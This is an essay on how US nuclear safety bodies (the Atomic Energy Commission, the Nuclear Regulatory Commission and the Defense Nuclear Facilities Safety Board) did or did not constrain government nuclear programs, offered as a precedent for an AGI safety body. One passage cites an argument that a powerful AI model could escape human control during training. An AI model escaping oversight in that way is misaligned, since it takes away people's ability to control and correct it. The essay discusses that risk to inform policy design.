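# Independent safety regulators of government nuclear programs as precedents for an AGI safety body

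## What it takes to stop a government program

A nuclear safety regulator is a public body that sets safety rules for work with reactors and radioactive material and checks that operators follow them. When a company owns a commercial power plant, a government agency regulates the company. But the United States government also does much nuclear work itself. It makes and dismantles warheads, runs research reactors, and operates reactors in submarines and aircraft carriers. Since 1946, Congress and successive presidents have tried several ways of putting a safety authority over that work, with uneven results. Their attempts test whether a government can bind itself to stop something dangerous that it badly wants to do. The same question applies to artificial intelligence, which some people now want the government to build itself.

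### When the operator is the state

Regulating a company works partly because the company cannot fire its regulator. A utility that loses an argument over a safety rule can sue, lobby or comply. When the state owns the dangerous activity, those who run it, those who write its safety rules and those who enforce them may all answer to the same president. The clearest case is the weapons complex. *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* of the U.S. Code (govinfo) describes the Secretary of Energy as "operator and regulator" of the country's defense nuclear facilities. The Secretary settles disagreements between production managers and safety staff at the Department of Energy (DOE), and the president can settle disagreements between the Secretary and other executive agencies. A cautious Secretary may still decide well, but nobody below the Secretary is in a position to refuse.

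Such a chain is mostly under pressure to produce. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), the government kept independent overseers away from the weapons plants during the Cold War to maximize output, and workers, neighbors and the surrounding land suffered serious harm. The association is an advocacy group, but DOE's own account is consistent with this. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), a DOE briefing, traces the 1988 reforms to growing concern about how well the department was protecting the public and its workers.

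Secrecy removes most of the checks that remain. The Army built and operated eight reactors between 1957 and 1976 to power remote bases. According to *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD* (Ponangi and Lutz, 2025), the operator sent a hazard report for each reactor to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that then built weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated it. AEC staff reviewed the report internally and gave administrative approval, and the government withheld the whole exchange from the public on national security grounds. Ponangi and Lutz conclude that nobody formally regulated these reactors. In civilian licensing, by contrast, the regulator publishes its safety evaluations and opponents can contest an application at a hearing. A court can only decide a case that somebody brings, and without the hazard report, neighbors have little basis for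 a lawsuit and reporters have little evidence for a story.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which the United States has ratified, requires governments to separate the regulator from anyone who promotes or uses nuclear energy. It covers only civilian reactors, so it does not require this separation for military programs.

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), the first of its ten key recommendations. The Commission, which advises Congress, defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. All 12 members voted for the report. Neither of the two specific actions they listed under this recommendation concerns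 safety. One is multiyear contracting authority for AI, cloud and data center companies, and the other is a defense priority rating for the supplies the project would need.

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, object that secret, centralized development would concentrate power and feed public suspicion of AI. They prefer an open, civilian-led program modeled on Apollo and do not ask for a safety veto. But a critic who expects a closed project to go ahead anyway might well make a safety veto a condition of support. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI work, but her list of safeguards includes a board with binding authority from Congress. Private companies still build the leading AI systems, and a centralized government project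 may never exist. The nuclear record shows what happens to such promises once a program is running.

### Veto, licensing, advice and self-regulation

A *veto* is the legal power to keep an activity from starting or continuing until the holder consents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the five-member body that has licensed civilian nuclear power since 1975, has a veto over power companies because they cannot lawfully run a reactor without its permission.

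*Licensing* makes an activity unlawful without prior permission from a regulator, which can attach conditions to that permission or withdraw it. For example, a commercial reactor license lasts at most 40 years, and the owner needs NRC approval to operate for up to 20 more. Licensing is the usual way to create a veto, but Congress could also empower an official to shut down work that never needed a license.

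An *advisory body* can investigate and recommend but cannot order or forbid. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (the Safety Board) in 1988 to advise the Secretary of Energy. The Safety Board must review the design of each new defense nuclear facility before construction begins, but under its statute, its actions in that review "may not delay or prevent" construction.

Under *self-regulation*, the organization that runs an activity also sets and enforces its safety rules, as DOE does at its weapons plants.

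These terms describe who holds the power, and they are a poor guide to how strict a body is. An advisory body can have binding powers to obtain information. According to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's (2023) compilation of its statute, the Board can issue subpoenas and impose reporting requirements that bind the Secretary. It cannot stop the work. Self-regulation can describe an office that approves everything, but it also describes Naval Reactors, the joint Navy and DOE organization that designs, runs and regulates the Navy's reactors. Its safety authority is part of the program and has great power within it.

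### Who oversees what today

| Nuclear work | Who runs it | Whose permission it needs | Position of the outside bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial power reactors; university and hospital research reactors | Companies and institutions | NRC | The NRC licenses |
| Weapons plants and other defense nuclear facilities | DOE and its contractors | DOE | The Safety Board advises |
| DOE reactors that do no defense work | DOE and its contractors | DOE | Outside both NRC licensing and the Safety Board's remit |
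| Military reactors on land | Defense Department or contractors | Army, DOE or NRC, depending on the project | The NRC licenses some of them |
| Ship and submarine reactors | Naval Reactors and the fleet | Naval Reactors | Outside both NRC licensing and the Safety Board's remit |

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires any "person" to have a license for activities involving a reactor, but Congress excluded DOE and its contractors from the definition of "person". The Defense Department and its contractors are also exempt when the president so designates. Ponangi and Lutz count 94 commercial power reactors and 29 research and test reactors that the NRC regulated in 2025. DOE authorizes its own reactors one at a time under internal rules. Two of its best-known research reactors, at Oak Ridge and in Idaho, have never gone through NRC licensing.

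The Safety Board's jurisdiction also has gaps. It covers most of the weapons complex, which the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) runs as a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE, and Sosson lists five sites where the Board keeps resident inspectors. But Congress excluded naval propulsion, the transport of nuclear explosives and material, and the safety of the atomic weapons themselves, although the Board is allowed to see weapons information it needs for its other duties.

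Whether a reactor needs a license depends on who owns it and for what purpose, and hardly at all on how hazardous it is. The Defense Department's research reactor at its radiobiology institute runs under an NRC license, its reactor at White Sands Missile Range runs under an Army permit, and DOE is authorizing the department's mobile reactor, Project Pele. The division of responsibility between agencies also changes. In August 2025, following an executive order, DOE announced that it would work to authorize 11 reactor projects from 10 private companies by July 4, 2026. Another order of May 2025 directed the NRC to speed its review of designs that DOE or the Defense Department has already tested, and to look only at risks those agencies had "not already addressed". A decision by a self-regulating agency can therefore narrow what the licensing agency examines later.

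Suppose Congress set up a strong licensing system for private AI developers, and a later government moved the most advanced work into a state project. If the law followed the nuclear pattern, the regulator could lose authority over that work just as it became most dangerous.

### Six questions for any safety body

Whether a body could actually stop a government program depends on the answers to six questions:

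1. Does work need the body's consent before it starts?
2. Can the body halt work that is already under way?
3. Can it see what it needs to see?
4. Who can remove its members, or leave their seats empty?
5. Does it have its own experts and its own money?
6. Who can override it, and must the override be public?

A body can have an impressive answer to one of these six questions and still be useless, because a government that wants to go ahead usually needs only one way around it. For example, the law might require an agency's written consent before every experiment, while the agency depends on the experimenters for security clearances. The agency could then sign for work it has not been able to inspect, or refuse everything until somebody changes the law, but either way it would not be judging whether the experiment is safe.

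The need for prior consent matters most when the body does nothing. Work that requires a license must wait until the agency issues one, but if the body can only object, work can proceed when it says nothing. The construction clause in the Safety Board's statute makes this explicit by covering the Board's "failure to act" as well as its actions. A president who leaves a licensing commission without a quorum, the number of sitting members it needs to act formally, may therefore hold up his own program, unless the law lets the staff sign in the members' place. If he leaves an advisory board without a quorum, the program can continue without the board's formal criticism.

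Prior consent, however, does little about dangers that appear later. Sosson reports that aging infrastructure is still one of the Safety Board's main concerns. In AI, new dangers could emerge much faster. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a powerful model could escape human control before its training is complete, and that new capabilities can surprise even the developers. If she is right, a body that can approve a training run but not interrupt it loses most of its influence once the run starts.

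A safety regulator can have a broad legal right to information and still not get it in practice. The Secretary of Energy must give the Safety Board "prompt and unfettered access" to facilities, staff and information, and may refuse information only to a person who lacks a clearance or does not need the material for their duties. But the Secretary also grants the clearances, and so has some control over who falls under the exception. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that the Board's chair told Congress in summer 2026 that the Board could not get unredacted reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous work or operational databases. DOE typically gives the Board more than 3,000 documents a year, according to Sosson. Both statements can be true, because thousands of documents may still not include the schedules inspectors need to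 know when to visit.

A president can weaken a board without dismissing anyone, by letting members' terms run out and not nominating replacements. *For-cause removal protection*, a statutory rule that the president may dismiss an official only for stated faults such as neglect of duty, does not prevent this. If the president has sent the Senate no nominee for a Safety Board seat 180 days after a term expires, the statute requires a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee with reasons and a plan, and further reports at least every 90 days until there is a nomination. The statute sets no stronger penalty. *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), from the campaigning website nuclear-news, reported that the Board had one sitting member in August 2026, when it needs three for a quorum.

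A safety body can perhaps survive a shortage of staff and money longer than any other weakness. The Safety Board may hire the equivalent of 130 full-time employees and, with the NRC's consent, may also draw on the advice of NRC staff. Without engineers of its own or on loan, a body can read the operator's analysis but cannot redo it. The officials who approved the Army's reactors from the operators' hazard reports were in this position. Congress, which authorizes the Safety Board's funds year by year, could put the Board in the same position by cutting its budget.

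Every American safety body can be overridden, if only by Congress, but an official who overrides the Safety Board must give reasons. When the Secretary of Energy rejects a Board recommendation and the Board reaffirms or revises it, the Secretary must make a final decision, publish the reasoning and report it to committees in both houses. If the Board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health, the decision passes to the president, who must also give the committees reasons. Having to explain the decision publicly may deter an official from overriding the Board. But the duty to publish does not cover classified information, and most of what mattered in an AGI project modeled on the Manhattan Project would presumably be classified, so only the committees would see the explanation.

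The government can sometimes bypass a safety regulator without responding to it or reversing any of its decisions. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the president can authorize the Defense Department to acquire or operate a reactor for military purposes, and the NRC's licensing rules then do not apply to it. An AGI safety body could have a complete veto on paper and lose it in the same way, through an order designating the project as military, unless Congress had barred this exemption in advance.

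## The Atomic Energy Commission as promoter and regulator, 1946 to 1974

Congress created the AEC mainly to develop weapons, with civilian uses a distant second. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, five civilian commissioners ran a government monopoly on atomic technology. The government owned every reactor and all the nuclear fuel, so there was no private operator to license. According to *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (Buck, 1983), military programs took most of the commissioners' time and money for two decades, and the budget was not split about evenly between weapons and peaceful uses until 1966.

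Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954, mainly because officials feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would be first to build a nuclear power industry. The new act let private companies own reactors. Congress instructed the AEC to encourage "widespread participation" in atomic energy and also to write rules protecting the public from its hazards. The AEC's five commissioners were now responsible for making bombs, promoting nuclear power and deciding whether a power plant was safe enough to build. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, judge that these jobs "proved to be incompatible" within one agency. Walker and Wellock were both historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's licensing work.

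Members of Congress had noticed the conflict of interest. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history of early nuclear regulation, reports that the idea of two separate agencies came up in 1954. But the two agencies would have competed for the few engineers who understood reactors, and the technology was so new that a separate regulator and developer might have worked at cross-purposes. These problems seemed more serious than the conflict of interest.

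### How the conflict worked inside the agency

In 1956, companies that wanted to build reactors applied to the AEC's Division of Civilian Application, which wrote the licensing rules and also helped companies enter the business. Harold Price, the agency lawyer who ran the division, had planned for only a small technical staff and expected the AEC's program divisions, which did the development work, to handle the technical analysis. A hazards staff of a reactor engineer, a reactor physicist and two secretaries joined his division in late 1955 and grew to 14 professionals within a year. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, made its own review. Both sets of advice went to the commissioners, who made the final decision.

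People moved easily between these jobs. One of Price's two deputies came from the AEC's Production Division and had earlier worked on plutonium at Los Alamos. The other, C. Rogers McCullough, was on leave from the Monsanto Chemical Company. He oversaw the hazards staff from late summer 1956 to mid-1957 while chairing the Safeguards Committee, which was supposed to give a second opinion on that staff's work. Mazuzan and Walker report that this dual role worried some committee members.

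The commissioners cared about safety, if only because a serious accident could have destroyed the industry, but they worried at least as much about strict rules. In 1955, Commissioner Willard Libby told his colleagues that "our great hazard" was that unnecessary regulation would kill atomic power at birth. The AEC also tested nuclear weapons, which affected how the commissioners saw safety standards. In 1956, an international committee of radiation experts sharply lowered its recommended exposure limits, and AEC chairman Lewis Strauss was concerned. Libby reassured him that the agency already met the new limits and that the experts were not calling bomb tests dangerous.

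In 1961, the AEC removed its regulatory staff from the control of the general manager, who ran the agency's operations, and put them under a director who reported directly to the commissioners. Two years later, the staff moved from the headquarters in Germantown, Maryland, to offices in Bethesda. This gave the regulators some distance from the developers, but the commissioners still decided how much of the agency's research money went to safety experiments and how much to new reactors.

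The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for both houses of Congress, did not correct this imbalance, because it mostly wanted faster growth. At hearings in early 1955, its members urged the agency to keep licensing simple and quick. In 1956, two Democrats on the committee introduced a bill that would have made the AEC build six pilot power plants, each with a different design. The bill failed narrowly. The AEC preferred to leave construction to private companies, so it badly needed them to show progress.

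### The Fermi reactor and the advisers' letter

In January 1956, the AEC received the first application under its program to subsidize demonstration reactors. The Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, wanted to build the Enrico Fermi plant on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the center of Detroit and 30 miles from Toledo. The plant would use a fast breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes, cooled by liquid sodium. Engineers knew much less about breeders than about the water-cooled reactors in earlier applications.

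They also had a recent reason for caution. Reactor designers want the nuclear reaction to weaken as the core heats up, so that the reactor tends to correct itself. Tests on the AEC's small experimental breeder in Idaho had shown that under some conditions its reaction grew stronger instead. In November 1955, scientists there ran another test, raising the power while cutting the flow of coolant. They knew the core might melt and had a plan for shutting the reactor down quickly. But the operator misunderstood a signal and began to lower the control rods with a slow motor. The chief scientist noticed and hit the fast shutdown control. The incident took less than two seconds, but part of the core still melted.

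The Safeguards Committee reviewed the Fermi reactor's design and told the AEC in a letter dated June 6, 1956, that there was "insufficient information" to give assurance that the reactor could run at the site without danger to the public. It asked for a much larger research program and doubted that the answers would come in time for the company's planned start. The AEC was designing a larger experimental breeder that could have served as something like a prototype, but did not expect to operate it before 1959. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard physicist who led the committee's work on the project, was one of the committee's more optimistic members, but even he wrote that new technologies always produce surprises and that the point of a prototype is to find them. Brooks thought the committee should take the most cautious position and let the commissioners decide how much risk to accept, given the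 project's national importance. This division of labor was unsound because the commissioners were also the project's sponsors.

Strauss soon showed that he had prejudged the construction permit. On June 28, a congressman accused him of having little to show for the AEC's reliance on private industry. Strauss replied that the company would break ground on August 8 and that he intended to be there, though the AEC had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day, Commissioner Thomas Murray, who was asking for more research money, read the conclusions of the committee's letter into the record. He also described the letter to Senator Clinton Anderson, the chairman of the Joint Committee.

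Anderson asked for a copy of the letter. The AEC sent one but asked that it be kept "administratively confidential", and the Joint Committee returned it. The governor of Michigan also asked for a copy, and the agency refused, saying the letter was an internal document. AEC officials argued that advisers would be less frank if outsiders could read their advice. That is a fair concern, but the people living near the site had a stronger claim to know that the government's own experts were not satisfied.

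In July, the company promised further tests, and the AEC's staff, who had been more optimistic than the committee, recommended a permit. The commissioners approved it three to one in early August, with Murray against. They added the word "conditional" to show that the company would have to settle the safety questions before it could operate the plant. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that they were doing something they "ordinarily would not do", but said that waiting for reasonable assurance might delay a very important program.

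Several labor unions then challenged the permit. According to *Atomic Energy Law*, a case note in the *Michigan Law Review*, they claimed that the reactor would endanger their members' health, safety and property. The AEC held formal hearings and upheld its decision in 1959. A federal appeals court set the permit aside, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 1961 in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians*. The Court held that Congress had intended a step-by-step process. To allow construction, the AEC needed only reasonable assurance that a reactor of this general type could run safely at the site. It could leave the definitive safety finding until the company applied for an operating license. The Court also held that the AEC did not need "compelling reasons" to allow a reactor near a large city, and it refused to assume that the agency would abuse its power later.

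The ruling left the AEC's legal veto intact, because the company still needed a separate operating license to run the reactor. But according to Strauss, the company had already spent $8 million by June 1956, before it even had a construction permit. The AEC was unwilling to delay the project at that stage, and it would have found it much harder to refuse an operating license once the company had spent the rest of the money and finished the plant.

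### Licensing reform and the cost of an accident

The Joint Committee's anger over Fermi led to reform. Anderson had his staff study whether to split the AEC. The staff advised against a split, mostly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Anderson instead proposed to make the Safeguards Committee a permanent body by law, publish its reports on license applications and require a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked all three ideas, but Anderson attached them to a bill the agency badly wanted, and Congress passed the bill with all three in August 1957.

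That bill, the Price-Anderson Act, dealt with the cost of a reactor accident. Private insurers would cover at most $60 million per reactor, which was far more than any other industry could get but probably too little for a disaster. A General Electric executive told Congress that without government insurance his company would stop work on a plant it was building in Illinois. Congress agreed to provide another $500 million per accident, a figure that was not based on any damage estimate. The AEC had at first opposed any ceiling because nobody could reliably estimate the possible damage, and Walker and Wellock write that Anderson chose the number "rather arbitrarily" to avoid giving the industry a blank check.

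The AEC therefore had to judge the danger of reactors while lobbying for a law that would limit their owners' liability for accidents. It also never found a satisfactory way to estimate how likely a severe accident was. In 1972, after licensing reactors for more than 15 years, it commissioned a major study of the question from Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His final report, which appeared after the AEC's abolition, concluded that the risks were very small compared with those of fires, dam failures and other hazards. Critics objected that he had missed many possible paths to an accident, and in 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the report's summary.

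### The core cooling tests and hearings

Utilities ordered 20 nuclear units in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Many of the new plants were four or five times as powerful as any reactor with an operating record, which created a problem the AEC had not faced with smaller reactors. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the core can melt unless an emergency system floods it with water. Engineers had assumed that even if the core melted, the containment building, a thick structure around the reactor, would keep the radioactive material inside. But a larger core produces more heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged the buildings to match.

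The Safeguards Committee pushed the AEC to investigate, and in October 1967 an expert task force reported that a core meltdown could break through the containment if emergency cooling failed. Public safety now depended heavily on emergency cooling systems that engineers had hardly tested. The AEC had been planning a reactor in Idaho for such tests since the early 1960s, but poor management, design changes and a lack of money kept delaying it. The agency had moved funds from this and other safety research on existing reactors to developing breeder reactors. The Safeguards Committee and the regulatory staff, who could demand good evidence from power companies, complained but could not make their own agency pay for the experiments they needed.

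In smaller tests in late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho heated a model core nine inches long, let the water escape through a break and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the same break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, including its size (a power plant's core is 12 feet long), so the tests did not prove that the emergency systems would fail. But the result surprised the researchers and raised doubts about the AEC's methods for predicting what would happen in such an accident.

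The AEC tried to deal with the problem quickly and quietly. It was under pressure to license plants faster, and its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was asking President Nixon to support the breeder program. The agency tried to keep the test results from the public and even withheld information from the Joint Committee. In June 1971, before its own task force had finished studying the problem, it published interim rules for emergency cooling. The rules in effect limited the heat a reactor could produce and would have forced some plants to run at lower power. Still, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power, called them vague and meaningless. Some scientists at the AEC's own national laboratories expressed similar doubts in milder language.

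The agency then held public hearings, hoping to settle the question for all plants at once instead of arguing about it in every licensing case. The hearings began in early 1972, filled 135 days over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcripts. The hearings exposed disagreement among the AEC's own experts about the interim rules, and newspapers put it on their front pages. The final rule contained only small changes, although Walker and Wellock consider them important. It is hard to say how much safer the hearings made the reactors, but they let outsiders see a technical dispute that the agency had tried to settle on its own.

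### How a court forced the agency's hand

By then the AEC had also lost an important court case over the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in January 1970 and required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their activities. The AEC interpreted this duty narrowly. Under the rules it proposed that December, it would rely on other agencies' environmental assessments instead of making its own. Its licensing boards would consider environmental issues only if somebody raised them at a hearing, and not before March 1971. The staff already had too many applications to handle, and the agency feared environmental reviews would make licensing much slower.

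Environmental groups sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on the Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. In July 1971, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" made "a mockery of the Act". James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, persuaded his colleagues not to appeal, despite protests from utilities with plants that were almost ready to run. In October, he told an industry audience to no longer expect the AEC to fight their political and commercial battles, and said its role was now mainly that of a referee.

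In 1971, the environmental groups in the Calvert Cliffs case succeeded where the unions in the Fermi case had failed, probably because the groups asked the court to enforce a duty that Congress had imposed and the AEC was avoiding. A court can enforce such a duty without knowing how to design a reactor. The court could make the AEC examine the environmental effects, but the AEC would still decide whether to license the plant. The unions had wanted judges to overturn a decision about how much safety evidence was enough at the construction stage, and the Supreme Court left that decision to the AEC.

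### Reactors and plants that needed no license

Despite its weaknesses, civilian licensing gave outsiders several chances to intervene. A company seeking a license had to submit a safety analysis. After 1957, the process also required a published report from the Safeguards Committee and a public hearing. Opponents could then go to court, as they did over the Fermi reactor. The AEC's own production reactors and weapons plants had no outside licensing.

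During the Korean War, the AEC spent about $3 billion in three years on new plants, including two large reactors at Hanford in Washington State and five at the Savannah River site in South Carolina. Private companies ran most of this work under contract, but the AEC owned the plants, set the production goals and decided what was safe. It adopted the same expert recommendations on workers' radiation exposure that it later imposed on private companies, but unlike those companies, it had no outside body that could check whether it followed them.

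Until 1954, the agency had no central regulatory office. It relied on the physicist Edward Teller's Reactor Safeguard Committee, a forerunner of the later advisory panel. Teller recalled that friends had called it the "Committee for Reactor Prevention". The committee had considerable influence, but the commissioners did not want its advice on how to balance safety against the needs of a program, and they kept that decision for themselves.

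The AEC also judged the hazards of its own bomb tests. In March 1954, fallout from a test in the Pacific reached a Japanese fishing boat and put several of its crew in the hospital. The agency funded extensive research on fallout and published much of it, but Mazuzan and Walker find that it consistently gave the most reassuring interpretation of the evidence. After hearings in 1957, Representative Chet Holifield, one of the Joint Committee's strongest supporters of atomic power, accused the AEC of following a party line that played down the danger. Some scientists proposed giving the evaluation of radiation hazards to the U.S. Geological Survey, which did not develop weapons.

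Outsiders could sometimes challenge a government project even when there was no license to contest. In 1970, the AEC announced plans to bury highly radioactive waste in an abandoned salt mine near Lyons, Kansas, before it had thoroughly studied the rock or the groundwater. The state geologist and other scientists objected, and by 1972 they had been proved right. They could not veto the plan, but it was public and they could study the site themselves. Scientists who lived near secret weapons plants could not do this, and those plants had no outside safety body until Congress created the Safety Board in 1988.

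### The case for the AEC

Critics compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse, but one reasonable defense of its dual role is that, in the early years, nearly everyone who understood reactor accidents worked for the agency or its contractors. Teller's committee asked designers to imagine the worst possible accident and show that their safety systems would prevent it, and then tried to think of a worse one. Mazuzan and Walker call this the first attempt in any major industry to foresee disasters instead of learning from them. From 1951, the agency also required a written report on the hazards of each planned reactor. The Fermi company later had to submit a similar report to get an operating license. Civilian regulation therefore inherited methods that people inside the government program had developed.

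The regulatory staff also made demands that the industry resented. They required backup safety equipment and assumed bad conditions when assessing designs. The agency informally ruled out reactors in the middle of cities. In June 1971, it proposed design goals that would in effect cut permissible radioactive releases by a factor of about 100, although most plants already released less than 3 percent of what the old limits allowed. One utility executive compared the licensing process to the Spanish Inquisition. Understaffing caused some of the industry's frustration. Between 1965 and 1970, the regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent while its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 percent, and the average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months.

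This evidence makes it hard to claim that the AEC ignored safety, since its own engineers and advisers found many of the most serious problems. But they often lost the argument when a safety concern threatened a project or schedule the commissioners valued. Outside pressure was behind some of the stricter rules. The 1971 limits on radioactive releases, for example, followed a public campaign by two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory and Minnesota's attempt to set much tighter limits of its own.

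A separate regulator in 1954 might not have done much better. It would have had few experts, and the same Joint Committee would have pressed it to hurry. But without a breeder program of its own, it would have had no reason to hide test results to protect one. The argument that experts were scarce also became weaker as the industry grew. By 1971, Schlesinger himself was saying that nuclear power was close to maturity and no longer needed the AEC's protection. Congress split the agency in October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The licensing staff went to the new NRC, while the weapons plants went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which both ran them and oversaw their safety.

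## The 1974 split and the licensing power of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Critics had talked about separating the promoters of nuclear power from its regulators since 1954, but Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) mainly because the country was short of energy. In 1971, President Nixon proposed a single department for energy and natural resources. It would have taken over the AEC's research policy and funding and left the agency otherwise intact, with promoters and regulators still under the same commissioners. By June 1973, he instead wanted an Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), built on the AEC's laboratories, that would also work on coal, solar power and other sources. The AEC's licensing staff did not fit easily into such an agency, and the new plan gave them their own commission. In November, during the Arab oil embargo, Nixon asked Congress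 on television to pass this part of his reorganization first.

The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), a report on the Senate's version of the bill, mentions separating regulation from promotion only after two other purposes. The first was to consolidate energy research so that the country could become self-sufficient as early as 1984, and the second was to upgrade nuclear regulation. The committee called separation an "additional purpose" that responded to growing criticism of the AEC. The White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), the file prepared for President Ford when the final bill reached him, contains a budget office memo that lists three major purposes in a similar order: consolidating research, separating regulation from promotion ("a reform long sought by many groups"), and creating a council to coordinate energy policy.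 Even the AEC recommended that Ford sign the bill. He did so on October 11, 1974, and according to Wellock and Boyle, both new agencies opened on January 19, 1975.

The critics had more influence on the details. The administration's bill would have renamed the AEC the Nuclear Energy Commission and let its sitting commissioners stay without a new Senate vote. Environmental groups told the committee that the regulator needed adequate power of its own. The senators agreed that the AEC's regulatory division had been "weak and undernourished". In 1969, the division received $9 million of the AEC's $239 million budget for developing and regulating civilian reactors, and by 1974 its share was still only 14 percent. The committee required Senate confirmation for every commissioner. It also gave the regulator a research office with guaranteed access to ERDA's laboratories. Under the administration's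 plan, the regulator would have had to rely on ERDA's staff or outside contractors for safety research, much as the AEC's regulators had when they could not get funding for their emergency cooling tests.

The final law included the research office, but the new commission still drew on the old agency's people. *The transformation of the NRC* (Geiger, 2026) finds that four of the first five commissioners had AEC experience.

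### What the split left alone

The NRC received only the AEC's licensing and related regulatory work, and ERDA took over everything else. The White House expected ERDA to have about $4.2 billion and 7,100 employees in its first year, compared with $140 million and 1,900 employees for the NRC. About 85,000 people who worked for the contractors that ran the AEC's laboratories and plants also went to ERDA.

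The largest item in ERDA's planned budget was military development and production, at $1.54 billion, although Nixon and Ford had presented ERDA as an energy agency. The Senate Committee on Government Operations expected ERDA to run the military programs "in much the same manner as is now the case in the AEC". The committee asked for a one-year study of whether to move them to the Defense Department, but did not argue in its report for an outside regulator. Apart from a few demonstration reactors and waste facilities, ERDA's sites needed no NRC license, and this remained true when ERDA became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

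Congress had therefore ended the conflict of interest in civilian nuclear power but kept it in the weapons program. It focused on civilian power because private companies were planning reactors across the country, and the AEC projected growth from 43 reactors to about 1,000 by 2000. The critics who testified in 1973 and 1974 were mostly worried about these commercial plants.

### From application to license

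For most of the NRC's history, a company that wanted to build a power reactor has had to follow the same basic steps, although the agency has been rewriting many of its rules since 2025. In its application, the company describes the site and the design, analyzes possible accidents and tries to show that the plant's safety systems would protect the public. NRC engineers question the company, check its analysis and publish their own safety evaluation. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which Congress kept after the split, reviews the application separately. It reports to the commissioners in public, so the NRC cannot easily hide an awkward letter from the committee's reviewers, as the AEC tried to do over the Fermi reactor.

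The next step is a hearing, which the Atomic Energy Act has required for every construction permit, even if nobody objects. Neighbors, states and others with an interest in the outcome can also ask for a hearing on an operating license. A licensing board, usually with three members, hears the evidence, and the applicant has the burden of proof. A losing party can appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal court of appeals. The court reviews whether the NRC followed the law and had reasonable evidence for its decision, without deciding for itself whether the reactor is safe.

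The NRC kept the AEC's two-step procedure, including the weakness that the Fermi case had exposed. Since 1989, companies have also been able to apply for a combined license, which settles most safety questions before construction starts.

Some of the most important conditions of a license are the technical specifications, which set the plant's operating limits and which the company cannot change without NRC approval. NRC resident inspectors, who are based at the site, watch how the company runs the plant. If they or anyone else finds a serious problem, the NRC can order the company to change its operations, or it can suspend or revoke the license. The company can contest an order at a hearing and then in court, normally before the order takes effect. But if the NRC believes the danger is too urgent to wait, it can make the order effective immediately, so a reactor ordered to shut down stays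 off while the company contests the order.

A company has to show that its reactor is safe before the NRC will license it, so the reactor can't run while there is doubt. Once the plant has its license, the burden of proof shifts to the NRC, which has to justify an order to stop the reactor. A reactor whose safety is in doubt therefore tends to keep running, and the NRC's power to say no is harder to use, though legally as broad as before.

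### "Adequate protection"

Under the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC must find that a plant will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress did not define the phrase. The NRC applies it through detailed regulations, and normally presumes that a plant complying with them is safe enough. It requires "reasonable assurance" of safety, which is less than certainty.

A regulator with a veto needs some standard of this kind. Every reactor carries some risk, so an agency that demanded perfect safety would have to refuse every application. Without any standard, an agency could refuse or approve anything, companies would not know what to fix, and a court would have little basis for judging whether the agency had abused its power. The standard also helps officials resist pressure, since they can point to a legal duty when someone tells them a project is too important to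 delay.

The NRC puts this duty before cost. *Five large nuclear power plants being shut down* (1979), an Associated Press story in the Fort Myers News-Press, reported that the agency was not allowed to consider the economic and social effects of its safety actions. But Meserve (2003), then NRC chairman, said in his memo *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* that the agency could try to avoid undue burdens on companies, though only after it had ensured adequate protection.

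The "adequate protection" standard gives little guidance on how much evidence the NRC needs before it shuts down a licensed plant. The agency answered that question differently in three well-known cases.

### Five reactors and a computer code

In December 1978, the owner of the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania reported that it had failed to complete the stress calculations for two piping systems with the proper computer code. When engineers redid the work, they noticed large differences between the original earthquake calculations and the results from a newer code. The company explained the differences to the NRC at a meeting on March 8, 1979. According to an NRC order issued that month, the old code calculated the loads from horizontal and vertical shaking separately and then added them algebraically. With this method, positive and negative loads partly cancel out. In a real earthquake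 they might not, and the pipes could come under much more stress than the designers had expected.

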